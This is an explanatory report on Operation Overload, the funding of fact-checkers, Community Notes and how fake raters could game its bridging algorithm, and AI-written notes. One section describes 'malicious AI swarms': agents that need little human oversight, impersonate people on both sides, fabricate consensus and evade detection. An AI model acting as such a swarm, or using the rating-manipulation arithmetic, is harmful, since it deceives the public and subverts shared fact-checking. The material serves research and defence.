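Donations don't create this conflict, but donors can stop giving at any time. In March, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort and fix the reports. In November, after the PHP flaws, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called on policymakers to support sustained investment. OpenSSF helps manage the March grants, so it has an interest in more funding, but its argument fits curl's experience. Stenberg's team needs people who will still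 be there next year, as do many projects that no bank relies on enough to fund.

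## Fact-checkers and Operation Overload

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that swamps fact-checkers on purpose, whereas most of the people who swamped curl with reports meant well or wanted a bounty. Since 2023, the people behind it have made fake videos and pictures and then written to fact-checkers to ask whether the material is real. Investigating the fakes takes time away from more important stories, and publishing a correction may show a fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

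### Shared standards without a shared editor

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. To sign its code, an organization has to treat all political sides alike, disclose its funding and methods, and correct its mistakes openly. Outside assessors check whether it does. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has a similar code for Europe. Neither network assigns stories or edits its members' work, and their main sanction is to withdraw approval. Losing approval can cost a member money, because Meta has required it from the fact-checkers it pays, and according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*, only verified signatories can apply for those grants.

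Other groups exist mainly to share information. SEE Check links fact-checkers in Southeast Europe. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) covers the EU and Norway. Its fact-checking coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that EDMO sends 55 organizations a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation they have found. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), published in July, introduced a section on foreign influence campaigns. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) says the section will track which fact-checkers have come across which known network. A monthly report can help people recognize a long campaign, but it is too slow to warn them about a video that is spreading today. Fact-checkers have to message one another directly to do that.

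### "Please check"

*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) describes the operators' method. Atanasova works for Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, and her coauthors work for CheckFirst, a Finnish software company.

The operators first post a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels. Websites aligned with the Kremlin repeat it, and accounts on X post it in replies to newsrooms. Finally, someone posing as a concerned citizen emails fact-checkers, with a subject line such as "Please check" and links to the earlier posts. A recipient who follows the links finds the same story in several places and may conclude that it is spreading on its own.

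Many of the fakes carry the logo of a real news organization. One video with Al Jazeera's logo claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had set fire to a DNA testing center because his results showed he was only 8 percent Ukrainian. Other fakes were pictures of anti-Ukrainian graffiti that probably never existed. Another video accused a French fact-checker of paying an artist to paint such graffiti so that she could blame Russia for it.

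In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's judgment and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible." Someone trying to fool CORRECTIV would be unlikely to want it to publicize a correction. This was one exchange with one anonymous sender, but it fits the rest of the campaign, in which the operators kept drawing fact-checkers' attention to their own fakes.

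### What twenty inboxes showed

One competent fact-checker can expose a fake, just as one engineer discovered the malware in LiteLLM after a computer crashed. But no single fact-checker could recognize the campaign, because each email looked like a question from a reader. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian fact-checking outlet Faktograf says the newsroom mistook the first few emails for legitimate inquiries.

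The activity on X came to light first, in January 2024, when the Russian activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP exposed accounts that were pressing newsrooms to verify anti-Ukrainian stories. They called the campaign Matryoshka, a name many researchers still use. CheckFirst and Reset Tech were following the same fakes on Telegram when they learned that fact-checkers were also getting emails about them. EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, coordinated the collection of evidence, and more than 20 organizations handed over emails in March and April.

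CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* analyzed 221 emails sent to 20 organizations, about 11 each, and found that most of the organizations had received identical ones. Comparing the emails showed each newsroom that it was one target among many, because unconnected readers in different countries don't write the same message. A newsroom that saw only its own emails could have thought they came from separate readers. The report also found that the operators had targeted more than 800 organizations on X with nearly 2,400 posts.

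The comparison came late, as the oldest emails dated from August 2023, ten months before the report appeared, and the operators had obtained plenty of publicity in the meantime. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organizations about roughly 50 of the fakes, some of which attracted dozens of articles each. Fact-checkers repeated one another's work because nobody could tell a newsroom that a colleague had already dealt with the story. Some repetition is useful, because a reader in Finland may never see a correction in French, but translating an existing correction takes much less work than investigating the fake again. Ukrainian and other Eastern European fact-checkers had been debunking these stories from the start, and the researchers recommended closer contact between them and their Western colleagues.

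### From hundreds of emails to 170,000

Exposure didn't discourage the operators. Before the 2024 US presidential election, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) reported that they had sent about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organizations between January and September. The dataset the company had obtained also showed emails coming from a home internet connection in Russia, which CheckFirst took as confirmation that the operation was based there. An IP address alone doesn't confirm that, since people can route their traffic through someone else's connection.

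*Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) summarizes earlier research that links Operation Overload to Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that run influence campaigns for Russia's presidential administration. The evidence for the link is circumstantial. It consists of similar tactics, shared distribution networks and a Telegram channel that appeared in a leaked presentation.

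In June 2025 CheckFirst and Reset Tech published their third report. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that they had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of content since September 2024, and that the fakes misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The emails were only a sample of the total, which the researchers estimate at up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients, according to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

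That is up to 700 emails per recipient in about eight months. A newsroom that spent ten minutes on each would lose almost 120 hours, but it would lose only about one hour if someone recognized each email and deleted it in five seconds. Pooling the emails therefore helped fact-checkers a great deal, even though it didn't reduce the number they received.

### How researchers established the use of AI

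CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 pieces of content in roughly the operation's first year and 587 in the eight months covered by the third report, an increase from about 19 a month to more than 70. They attributed the increase to free AI tools and concluded that AI had helped make most of the newer content. The researchers may also have become better at finding the content, since far more material was reaching them by then, but that probably doesn't explain a nearly fourfold rise.

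The researchers checked the images with SightEngine, a program that estimates whether AI made a picture. It gave a 99 percent likelihood that several pictures of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris came from Flux, an image generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. Such programs can be wrong even when they report high confidence, so the researchers wrote their own prompts for Flux, including "angry Muslim men," and got very similar pictures. Black Forest Labs told WIRED that its safeguards include metadata marking a picture as AI-generated, but the researchers found no metadata in the pictures they examined.

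Finding the original footage helped with the videos. In February 2025 the operators posted a video in which Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The university's YouTube channel had the original, in which she talks about a prize she had won. Comparing the two proves that someone replaced her words, but the conclusion that AI cloned her voice depends on how closely the new voice matches the original.

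Google Threat Intelligence Group used the same reasoning in May 2026. It described videos that begin with a real journalist's report and continue with a fabricated montage, narrated in what sounds like the same journalist's voice. Google called this "suspected" voice cloning because it inferred the cloning from the similarity between the voices. It also presented cloning as a likely advance in the campaign's tactics, but the operators had cloned Bourdon's voice 15 months earlier. Recorded Future (2024) had already found AI-generated voiceovers in the campaign, and *Stolen voices*, from the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), described more in early 2025.

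The campaign continued through 2026. Between June 30 and August 28, the German research center CeMAS documented 141 videos about state and local elections in Germany. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians from five parties of offenses including murder, corruption and fraud, or claimed they were addicts, Meyer reports. In September, *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) described 16 videos that combined real footage of American celebrities with altered sound and CNN's logo to make the celebrities seem to tell people not to vote for Democrats.

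The emails, however, showed no sign of AI as of mid-2025, which probably helped the defenders. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian fact-checker Raskrikavanje told SEE Check that the emails always came in English and used the same strong words, such as "scandal" and "shock." If a language model varied the wording for each newsroom, fact-checkers would learn much less from pooling the emails and would have to compare the links instead. The operators would find the links harder to vary, because they want many newsrooms to look at the same fake.

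### Whether the campaign still overloads anyone

About a year and a half into the campaign, SEE Check's article concluded that it no longer overloaded fact-checkers in Southeast Europe. Radojević said colleagues had quickly warned one another. They learned to recognize the emails and trained younger staff in digital security. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted every minute wasted on them, but the emails hadn't disrupted the newsroom's work as a whole.

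This conclusion rests on interviews with three newsrooms that the operators targeted. None of the newsrooms measured the time it had lost or saved, and a network of fact-checkers has some interest in showing that cooperation works. The interviews also leave out anyone who still mistakes the emails for real questions. Ilić worried about these people, because the operators also write to ordinary newsrooms whose journalists may never have heard of the campaign. Still, the claim is plausible for specialists, who need only seconds to delete an email they recognize.

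Radojević also warned that after months of harmless emails, a fact-checker may stop being careful, and then one of the links could install spyware.

### Publishing less about single fakes

The third report from CheckFirst and Reset Tech advised journalists to be wary of covering isolated fakes and to explain the broader campaign whenever they do. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) went further and recommended reporting on the operation only if a fake attracts notable attention from real users, the operators change tactics, or a large dataset reveals patterns that help people detect the content. ISD had examined about 300 of the operation's accounts and found hardly any genuine engagement. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like.

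Suppose 50,000 people read a correction. It convinces 80 percent of those who had believed the fake, but 1 percent of the other readers later remember the claim and forget that it was false. If one reader in a thousand had believed the fake, the correction convinces 40 people and misleads about 500. If one in ten had believed it, the correction convinces 4,000 and misleads 450. At these invented rates, publishing does more good than harm only if more than about one reader in 80 already believes the fake. For most of the operation's fakes, the share is probably much smaller.

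A fake can reach a wide audience very suddenly. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) covers the best-known example. In February 2025, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared a fake E! News video on X claiming that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. If a newsroom waited for signs of attention before checking such a video, millions of people could already have seen it. It would do better to check the fakes most likely to spread early and hold the results until someone needs them.

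Silence also leaves people who have already seen a false claim without a correction. A voter in Berlin who sees a video accusing a local candidate of murder may search for the claim and find only the posts that spread it. The voter would learn from an article about the whole campaign that such videos are often fake, but not whether this one is. The article might also make the voter doubt genuine recordings. Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, a problem known as the liar's dividend.

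A fact-checker can partly avoid this choice by publishing a short entry that people will find when they search for the claim, without promoting it on the front page or on social media. But this depends on search engines. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) criticizes Google for ending the feature that displayed fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results. The entries are still online, but a hurried reader is less likely to notice them.

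The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of Indian fact-checkers and media organizations, launched the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in 2024. Anyone can forward a suspicious video or audio clip to the unit's WhatsApp number. Its staff examine the clip with detection software, consult outside experts on difficult cases, and share their findings with partner fact-checkers and the person who sent the clip.

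A tip line suits a fake that few people have seen, because fact-checkers can answer those who ask without drawing anyone else's attention to it. The number of people who forward a clip also gives fact-checkers some idea of how far it has spread. But Overload's operators already pose as concerned citizens, and they could flood a tip line with messages under the same guise. Fact-checkers would then have to work out which senders were real.

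### What the platforms removed

Fact-checkers can't take down these posts. According to the third CheckFirst and Reset Tech report, Bluesky had suspended 65 percent of the operation's accounts on its platform, while X had taken "minimal action despite numerous reports." CheckFirst argued that X risked violating the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks.

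X appears to have been improving already. It removed 20 percent of the posts in ISD's sample in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 percent in the second. Bluesky and TikTok each removed more than 90 percent in the second quarter. ISD suggested that the platforms were looking harder for the posts or that the operators had become easy to catch. One of the operators' bot networks on X made all its reposts within the same minute, which very few groups of real people would do.

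Removal rates don't show how long a post stayed up. When the operation reached TikTok in May 2025, 13 accounts collected 3 million views before TikTok limited their reach. Bots may have supplied some of those views, since ISD found that several of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views.

In 2026 the operators began posting from other people's Bluesky accounts. ThreatCluster's *Bluesky accounts compromised in Russian disinformation campaign* reports that most of the accounts were old and dormant, and that the operators got in with leaked passwords. The accounts gave them real names and histories, much as someone may have gained a real contributor's standing in Fedora. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Bluesky removed up to a couple of thousand posts, which came in waves starting in April. One victim, at the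 Colorado School of Mines, learned of the post on his account from a newspaper reporter.

Digital Today's *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year, targeting state-linked activity* reports Bluesky's statement that it responded within hours of the first posts and cut their average views to 50. Milmo's *X suspends 800m accounts in one year* (2026) reports that X told members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in a year. Both companies were describing their own work, and both account totals include far more than this operation. X's total mostly reflects how many fake accounts people create there, and in the summer of 2026 the videos about German elections still spread mainly on X.

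### Who pays the fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are doing this work with less money. IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations in 71 countries. Although 62 percent had gained audience in 2025, 76 percent called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. AI also gives them more to check. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reported that AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of what the British organization fact-checks.

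On average, grants supplied 46.2 percent of the organizations' revenue in 2025 and Meta's fact-checking program supplied 34.3 percent, according to IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Only 10.9 percent of the organizations got no more than 24 percent of their income from any one source, so a single funder's decision could force deep cuts at most of them.

Two such decisions came in early 2025. Meta announced the end of its program in the United States, and the US government abruptly ended USAID's support for journalism abroad, which had paid for fact-checkers on several continents. American fact-checkers also lost much of their influence over what users saw when Meta withdrew, since the program had let them flag false posts on Facebook and Instagram.

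A Duke University count, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters' Lab 2026 census* (2026), found that 10 fact-checking projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. By June 1, 2026, 437 remained. IFCN received 51 eligible applications for grants to help organizations keep going, and gave $30,000 each to 25 of them. That amount might pay one fact-checker for a year in some countries and for a few months in others.

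Meta may withdraw further. In September, the German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026) that the company planned to test user-written Community Notes in 16 more countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks. European regulators, however, are pushing for more fact-checking. After a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, the European Commission said that TikTok and Meta would work more closely with fact-checkers, according to dpa-AFX's *EU* (2026).

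## Community Notes and the problem of false crowds

Operation Overload tried to wear out fact-checkers. Someone who wants to control Community Notes, where volunteers on X write and rate notes about misleading posts, could instead sign up as a rater many times under different false names.

X, then called Twitter, started Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. New contributors rate other people's notes before they can write their own, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). At first the company used majority rule, which let the larger political camp decide what appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), by Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, describes the company's switch in March 2022 to a bridging algorithm, which selects notes that people with different points of view find helpful.

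### How the algorithm scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then finds the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint, a positive or negative number, from that person's past ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. If a note appeals mainly to one side, the last term accounts for that support and the note's score stays low. The score measures the support that remains after accounting for lenient raters and shared politics.

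To appear on X, a note currently needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, as Laprevotte reports in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). It also needs a minimum number of helpful ratings. The algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, roughly as if each note started with nine ratings of zero. A note with 10 ratings needs them to average about 0.76 after the other terms in the formula are subtracted, while a note with 50 needs an average of only about 0.47. Since November 2025, X has also used a second scoring method that lets through some notes with fewer ratings.

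In a simple example without these refinements, the mean and everyone's leniency are zero, ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1, and ten have a viewpoint of −1. Note A pleases everyone in the larger camp and no one in the smaller one. The formula fits these ratings exactly if A has a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Note B pleases 80 percent of each camp, so its score is 0.8 and its viewpoint is 0. B therefore gets the higher score, even though A pleases 90 percent of all raters and B only 80 percent.

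In this example, a note's score is the average of the two camps' approval rates, regardless of their size. Each member of the smaller camp therefore has nine times as much influence as a member of the larger one. Suppose an attacker adds ten fake accounts that pass as members of the smaller camp and approve A. That camp's approval of A rises from zero to 50 percent, and A's score rises to 0.75.

| Note | Larger camp approves | Smaller camp approves | Raw average | Score |
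|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 |
| B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.8 |
| A, after ten false accounts approve it | 90 of 90 | 10 of 20 | 91% | 0.75 |
| B, after ten false accounts reject it | 72 of 90 | 8 of 20 | 73% | 0.6 |

If the ten accounts had joined the larger camp instead, A's score would have stayed at 0.5. Bridging protects the system against a big one-sided crowd, but it makes the smaller camp the weak point. (The scores in the table run higher than X's because of the zero mean, so they aren't comparable with the 0.40 threshold.)

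### How easily false raters could change the result

In *Gaming Consensus*, researchers from Stanford and X (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in a simulation based on real ratings. They found that a few coordinated accounts could have pushed up to 10.7 percent of below-median notes over the display threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and displayed notes attract new raters, who may vote them down. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X, so they had reason to emphasize these protections, but they also published the weakness.

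X has since started asking randomly chosen contributors to rate a note. It calculates a separate score from their ratings and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the overall one. Attackers can still choose which notes to rate, but only the accounts X asks can affect the separate score. If X asks one contributor in a hundred, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts.

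Suppressing a good note seems easier than promoting a bad one. In Laprevotte's tests of X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could promote only 4.0 percent of theirs. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Once about 12 percent of the raters consistently marked good notes as unhelpful, no good notes appeared, even though those raters weren't coordinating.

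On X, 12 percent would be roughly 180,000 of about 1.5 million raters, and few attackers could control that many accounts. But many notes get only a few dozen ratings, so an attacker who wants to suppress one note needs far fewer.

People have already tried to sway note ratings without using false accounts. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. X displayed it after about three hours. The person who made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day it was gone from the post. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. They can't be sure that the appeal removed the note, because notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini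 and Pröllochs, 2026) shows.

### Malicious AI swarms

The Telegram subscribers probably had similar views, which limits their influence under a bridging algorithm. But AI agents could pose as people from both camps. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

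Such a swarm could fabricate a consensus gradually. Its agents would first join different communities and learn their slang, beliefs and disputes. Later they would introduce the same claim in each community, worded to suit its members, and like one another's posts. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it, so a claim that appears to have support from both left and right can be especially convincing. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work best.

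Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as Overload's synchronized bots. Agents with different personalities and posting times would be harder to catch. On Community Notes, they would also have the varied rating histories that a false consensus requires. But X requires raters to verify a phone number, so false raters cost more to create than the false identities that agents used to deceive software maintainers.

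Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented evidence from their own predictions. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. But none of this is evidence of a working swarm. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI could overcome the limits of such human-run campaigns, which is plausible but untested.

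The paper's main proposal for defenders is a distributed "AI Influence Observatory," a network of universities, nonprofits and international institutions. Members would agree on common standards of evidence and combine technical data with reports from journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers. Approved researchers could analyze the data in a protected environment. An impartial international body could check the claims in serious cross-border cases and publish its findings, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

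The observatory would be a permanent version of the pooling that fact-checkers did with their Overload emails. But it couldn't remove anything, and much of the best evidence belongs to the platforms. The paper therefore also recommends that governments require platforms to disclose accounts they flag for coordinated behavior. Even then, a verified report would probably come too late for someone reading a false post today.

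A faster proposal in the same paper is for platforms to offer "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm, and to pool users' feedback into an early warning system. But a swarm could vote to clear its own propaganda and report its opponents, which is the weakness the observatory tries to avoid.

### Mali and Ethiopia

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) consider how swarms might affect African countries, using Mali and Ethiopia as examples. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, in which local specialists provide language skills and credibility and the models produce the volume.

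Mali and Ethiopia both have armed conflicts, restricted media and low or uneven trust in institutions. In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete for influence, while Ethiopia's government is better able to organize online campaigns itself. That complicates any plan that relies on the national government to detect manipulation, because the government may be responsible for some of it.

The shortage of training data in African languages affects both defenders and attackers. A detector trained mostly on English will probably do worse on posts in Bambara or Amharic, and is more likely to flag genuine speakers by mistake. An attacker's model may also write these languages badly, but a local writer can correct its text before it is posted. Defenders also need local speakers, who have to examine far more posts than the attacker produces.

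Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. This limits how many people a swarm can reach directly. But those who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may repeat a false consensus on the radio or in conversation. A correction attached to the original post won't reach people who hear the claim that way.

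If only a few dozen people rate notes in a language, one political camp may have just a handful of raters, and a few false accounts could outnumber them.

### Accurate but late

The notes X displays seem accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 97 percent of the notes examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Many authoritative sources cover vaccines, so notes about breaking news or politics may well be less accurate.

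Notes also reduce sharing. In another study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. But Laprevotte points out that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened. Cutting the remaining 20 percent by 46 percent would reduce the total by only about 9 percent.

Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure different things. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours from the post to the visible note, and ISD found a median of more than 15 hours. Fortune (2025) reported an average of 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022, which probably includes notes that waited a very long time. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* measures only the time between the writing of a note and the verdict, and gives a median of about six hours. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone writes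 a note.

X displays about 9 percent of notes, and the great majority of the rest stay in a category called "needs more ratings." Laprevotte examined about 530,000 of these that met every core condition except the minimum score. A third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that group, 44 percent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm withheld more than 40 percent of good notes even when every rater was honest. It withheld only 1.3 percent in a smaller test where everyone rated every note.

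Even notes with plenty of ratings may fail because raters disagree about them. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analyzed 1.9 million notes and data on political views in 13 countries, and traced this problem to the system's design. An accurate note about a candidate may never appear if that candidate's supporters reject it. Notes also fall short in crises. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, ISD found visible notes on only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims it sampled.

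Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes sooner. X would display a note if the ratings supporting it were stronger than those behind at least five notes already displayed. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition in each camp. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule added 35,945 to those X published. For notes that both methods displayed, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours.

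Randomly chosen raters found the added notes almost as helpful as those that only X's method had selected, with 85.8 percent of ratings favorable compared with 86.5 percent. The change would also make it harder for a single account to suppress notes, cutting its success rate from 24.4 percent of its targets to 5.6 percent. But it would make it easier to promote bad notes, as five coordinated accounts could promote 17.7 percent of their targets, up from 4.0 percent.

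### AI writes the notes and people rate them

In September 2025, X began accepting notes from AI writers. Anyone can build one, but it has to pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language before people see its notes. X then limits how many notes it can submit based on its record. It can submit 50 a day if the share of its notes that people rate helpful exceeds the share they rate unhelpful by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the difference is 20 points. Only people can rate the notes.

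AI writers soon wrote a large share of the notes. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the visible notes each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of visible ones, according to Miller and colleagues, who work for X.

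The R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes from the first seven months. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. The difference may come from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, including cryptocurrency scams that few raters look at.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer on X, compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts, and collected 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with more extreme views, especially on the right.

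Yet X displayed only 13 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. Their program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

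Raters most often criticized the AI notes for missing key points or for being unnecessary. Li and Bakker's program sometimes took jokes and personal opinions literally. It also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. AI writers may therefore be less useful to a crowd on deepfakes than on most other topics, yet they label posts as manipulated media about three times as often as people do.

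So far, X seems to have kept AI writers from swamping its raters the way AI-generated reports swamped software maintainers. The Community Writer tries to predict which notes will succeed, and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. In June its notes received 22 percent of all ratings but made up 52 percent of the visible notes, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per visible note as the other writers did. X now displays 86 percent more notes a day than just before the first AI writer arrived.

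But X trains the program on what raters have liked before, so it learns to write notes that people approve of, and people don't always approve of accurate ones. Both of its writing models are versions of Grok, made by the same company as X, so both could miss the same false claim. Human raters might catch the mistake, or they might trust a confidently worded note with several links.

### Reach, trust and ownership

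Supporters value the system's reach. Nearly a million people had written or rated a note by the end of 2024, far more than professional fact-checking organizations could employ. Research cited by Laprevotte found that people trust the notes more than simple warning labels, largely because a note explains what is wrong with the post. Supporters can also defend the requirement for agreement across camps, since a correction is unlikely to persuade a camp that rejects it.

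Critics reply that this withholds corrections on the most divisive subjects, where voters may need them most. Undecided readers could still learn from a note that committed supporters dislike. The choice of threshold depends partly on whether showing a wrong or biased note does more harm than showing none. By setting a high threshold, X treats a bad note as worse, which helps keep the notes credible but leaves many false posts without a note.

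The notes also depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers. AI writers frequently cite Reuters, the BBC, AFP Fact Check, Snopes and PolitiFact, according to the R Street Institute. In Li and Bakker's comparison, 3.9 percent of the AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7 percent of the human ones. Citations don't pay for the investigations behind them, and professional fact-checking networks are already losing money. If fact-checkers close, AI writers can still produce notes quickly, but they will have less to base them on.

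Volunteers may also be harder to keep. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4 percent, although participation grew in Japan. In a separate study, Indicator's researcher and two colleagues compared contributors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Contributors whose first note appeared were far more likely to write again, according to Laprevotte. The system rejects nine notes in ten, so it discourages many contributors.

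The dispute over ownership has sharpened since X's own program, the Community Writer, began writing about half of the visible notes. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that people clearly value notes from AI writers. Miller and colleagues add that the Community Writer follows the same rules as outside programs, and that X has published its code. The program can't approve its own notes, and people can still write about posts it ignores. But by supplying about half of the visible notes, X has a great deal of influence over which claims get corrected.

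X also publishes the scoring code and the ratings, which most of the studies of manipulation and delay relied on. An outsider can use them to recalculate the scores and discover that a group of raters is cheating or that the company has departed from its own formula. But X releases the data about 48 hours late, and only X can restore a missing note. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) on Meta's version of Community Notes praised X's openness, and Truong and colleagues note that neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers comparable access.

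## Mutual-aid help desks for people no one else protects

People whose accounts or savings have been stolen need direct help, which a note under a false post can't provide. Large companies can pay for emergency help, and some victims can go to the police. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation runs a helpline for people who often can do neither. Dawn reported that the helpline received 3,012 complaints in 2025, most of them about online harassment. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Crosses 3,000 Complaints in 2025* (2026) reports that 892 of the complaints came from cities without a cybercrime office, and that many victims had to travel long distances.

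Other help desks serve cryptocurrency users, activists and small water utilities. Their experts volunteer or work for nonprofits that don't charge the victim.

### An emergency line for stolen cryptocurrency

A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but normally nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so a victim has to save whatever the thief hasn't taken yet. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that started in late 2022, runs a free emergency line for these victims, called SEAL 911. Victims message a Telegram bot, which connects them with security researchers SEAL has vetted. SEAL says most messages get a response within minutes, but it doesn't promise to recover anyone's money.

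Many of the researchers work for competing companies. *On the Importance of the Security Alliance*, by the security firm Sigma Prime, credits their cooperation largely to trust in SEAL's founder, a researcher known as samczsun, who has rescued many projects and doesn't sell security services.

*Crypto security group SEAL handles surge in exploits in 2025* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that SEAL handled more than 1,800 requests in 2025, about 35 a week, and ran over 125 "war rooms," in which responders work together on an attack in progress. The workload has grown since. SEAL counted 45 incidents in the last week of August 2026 and averaged 80 a week in the four weeks to November 24, although requests and incidents may not be quite the same. *SEAL Observes Increase in Crypto Triage Activity in 2025* (Solomon M., 2025) puts the number of volunteers at 79. If that is still right, each volunteer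 would now have about one incident a week.

SEAL says it has rescued more than $75 million. Some victims might have saved part of that money by themselves or with someone else's help, so the figure is an upper limit on what would have been lost without SEAL.

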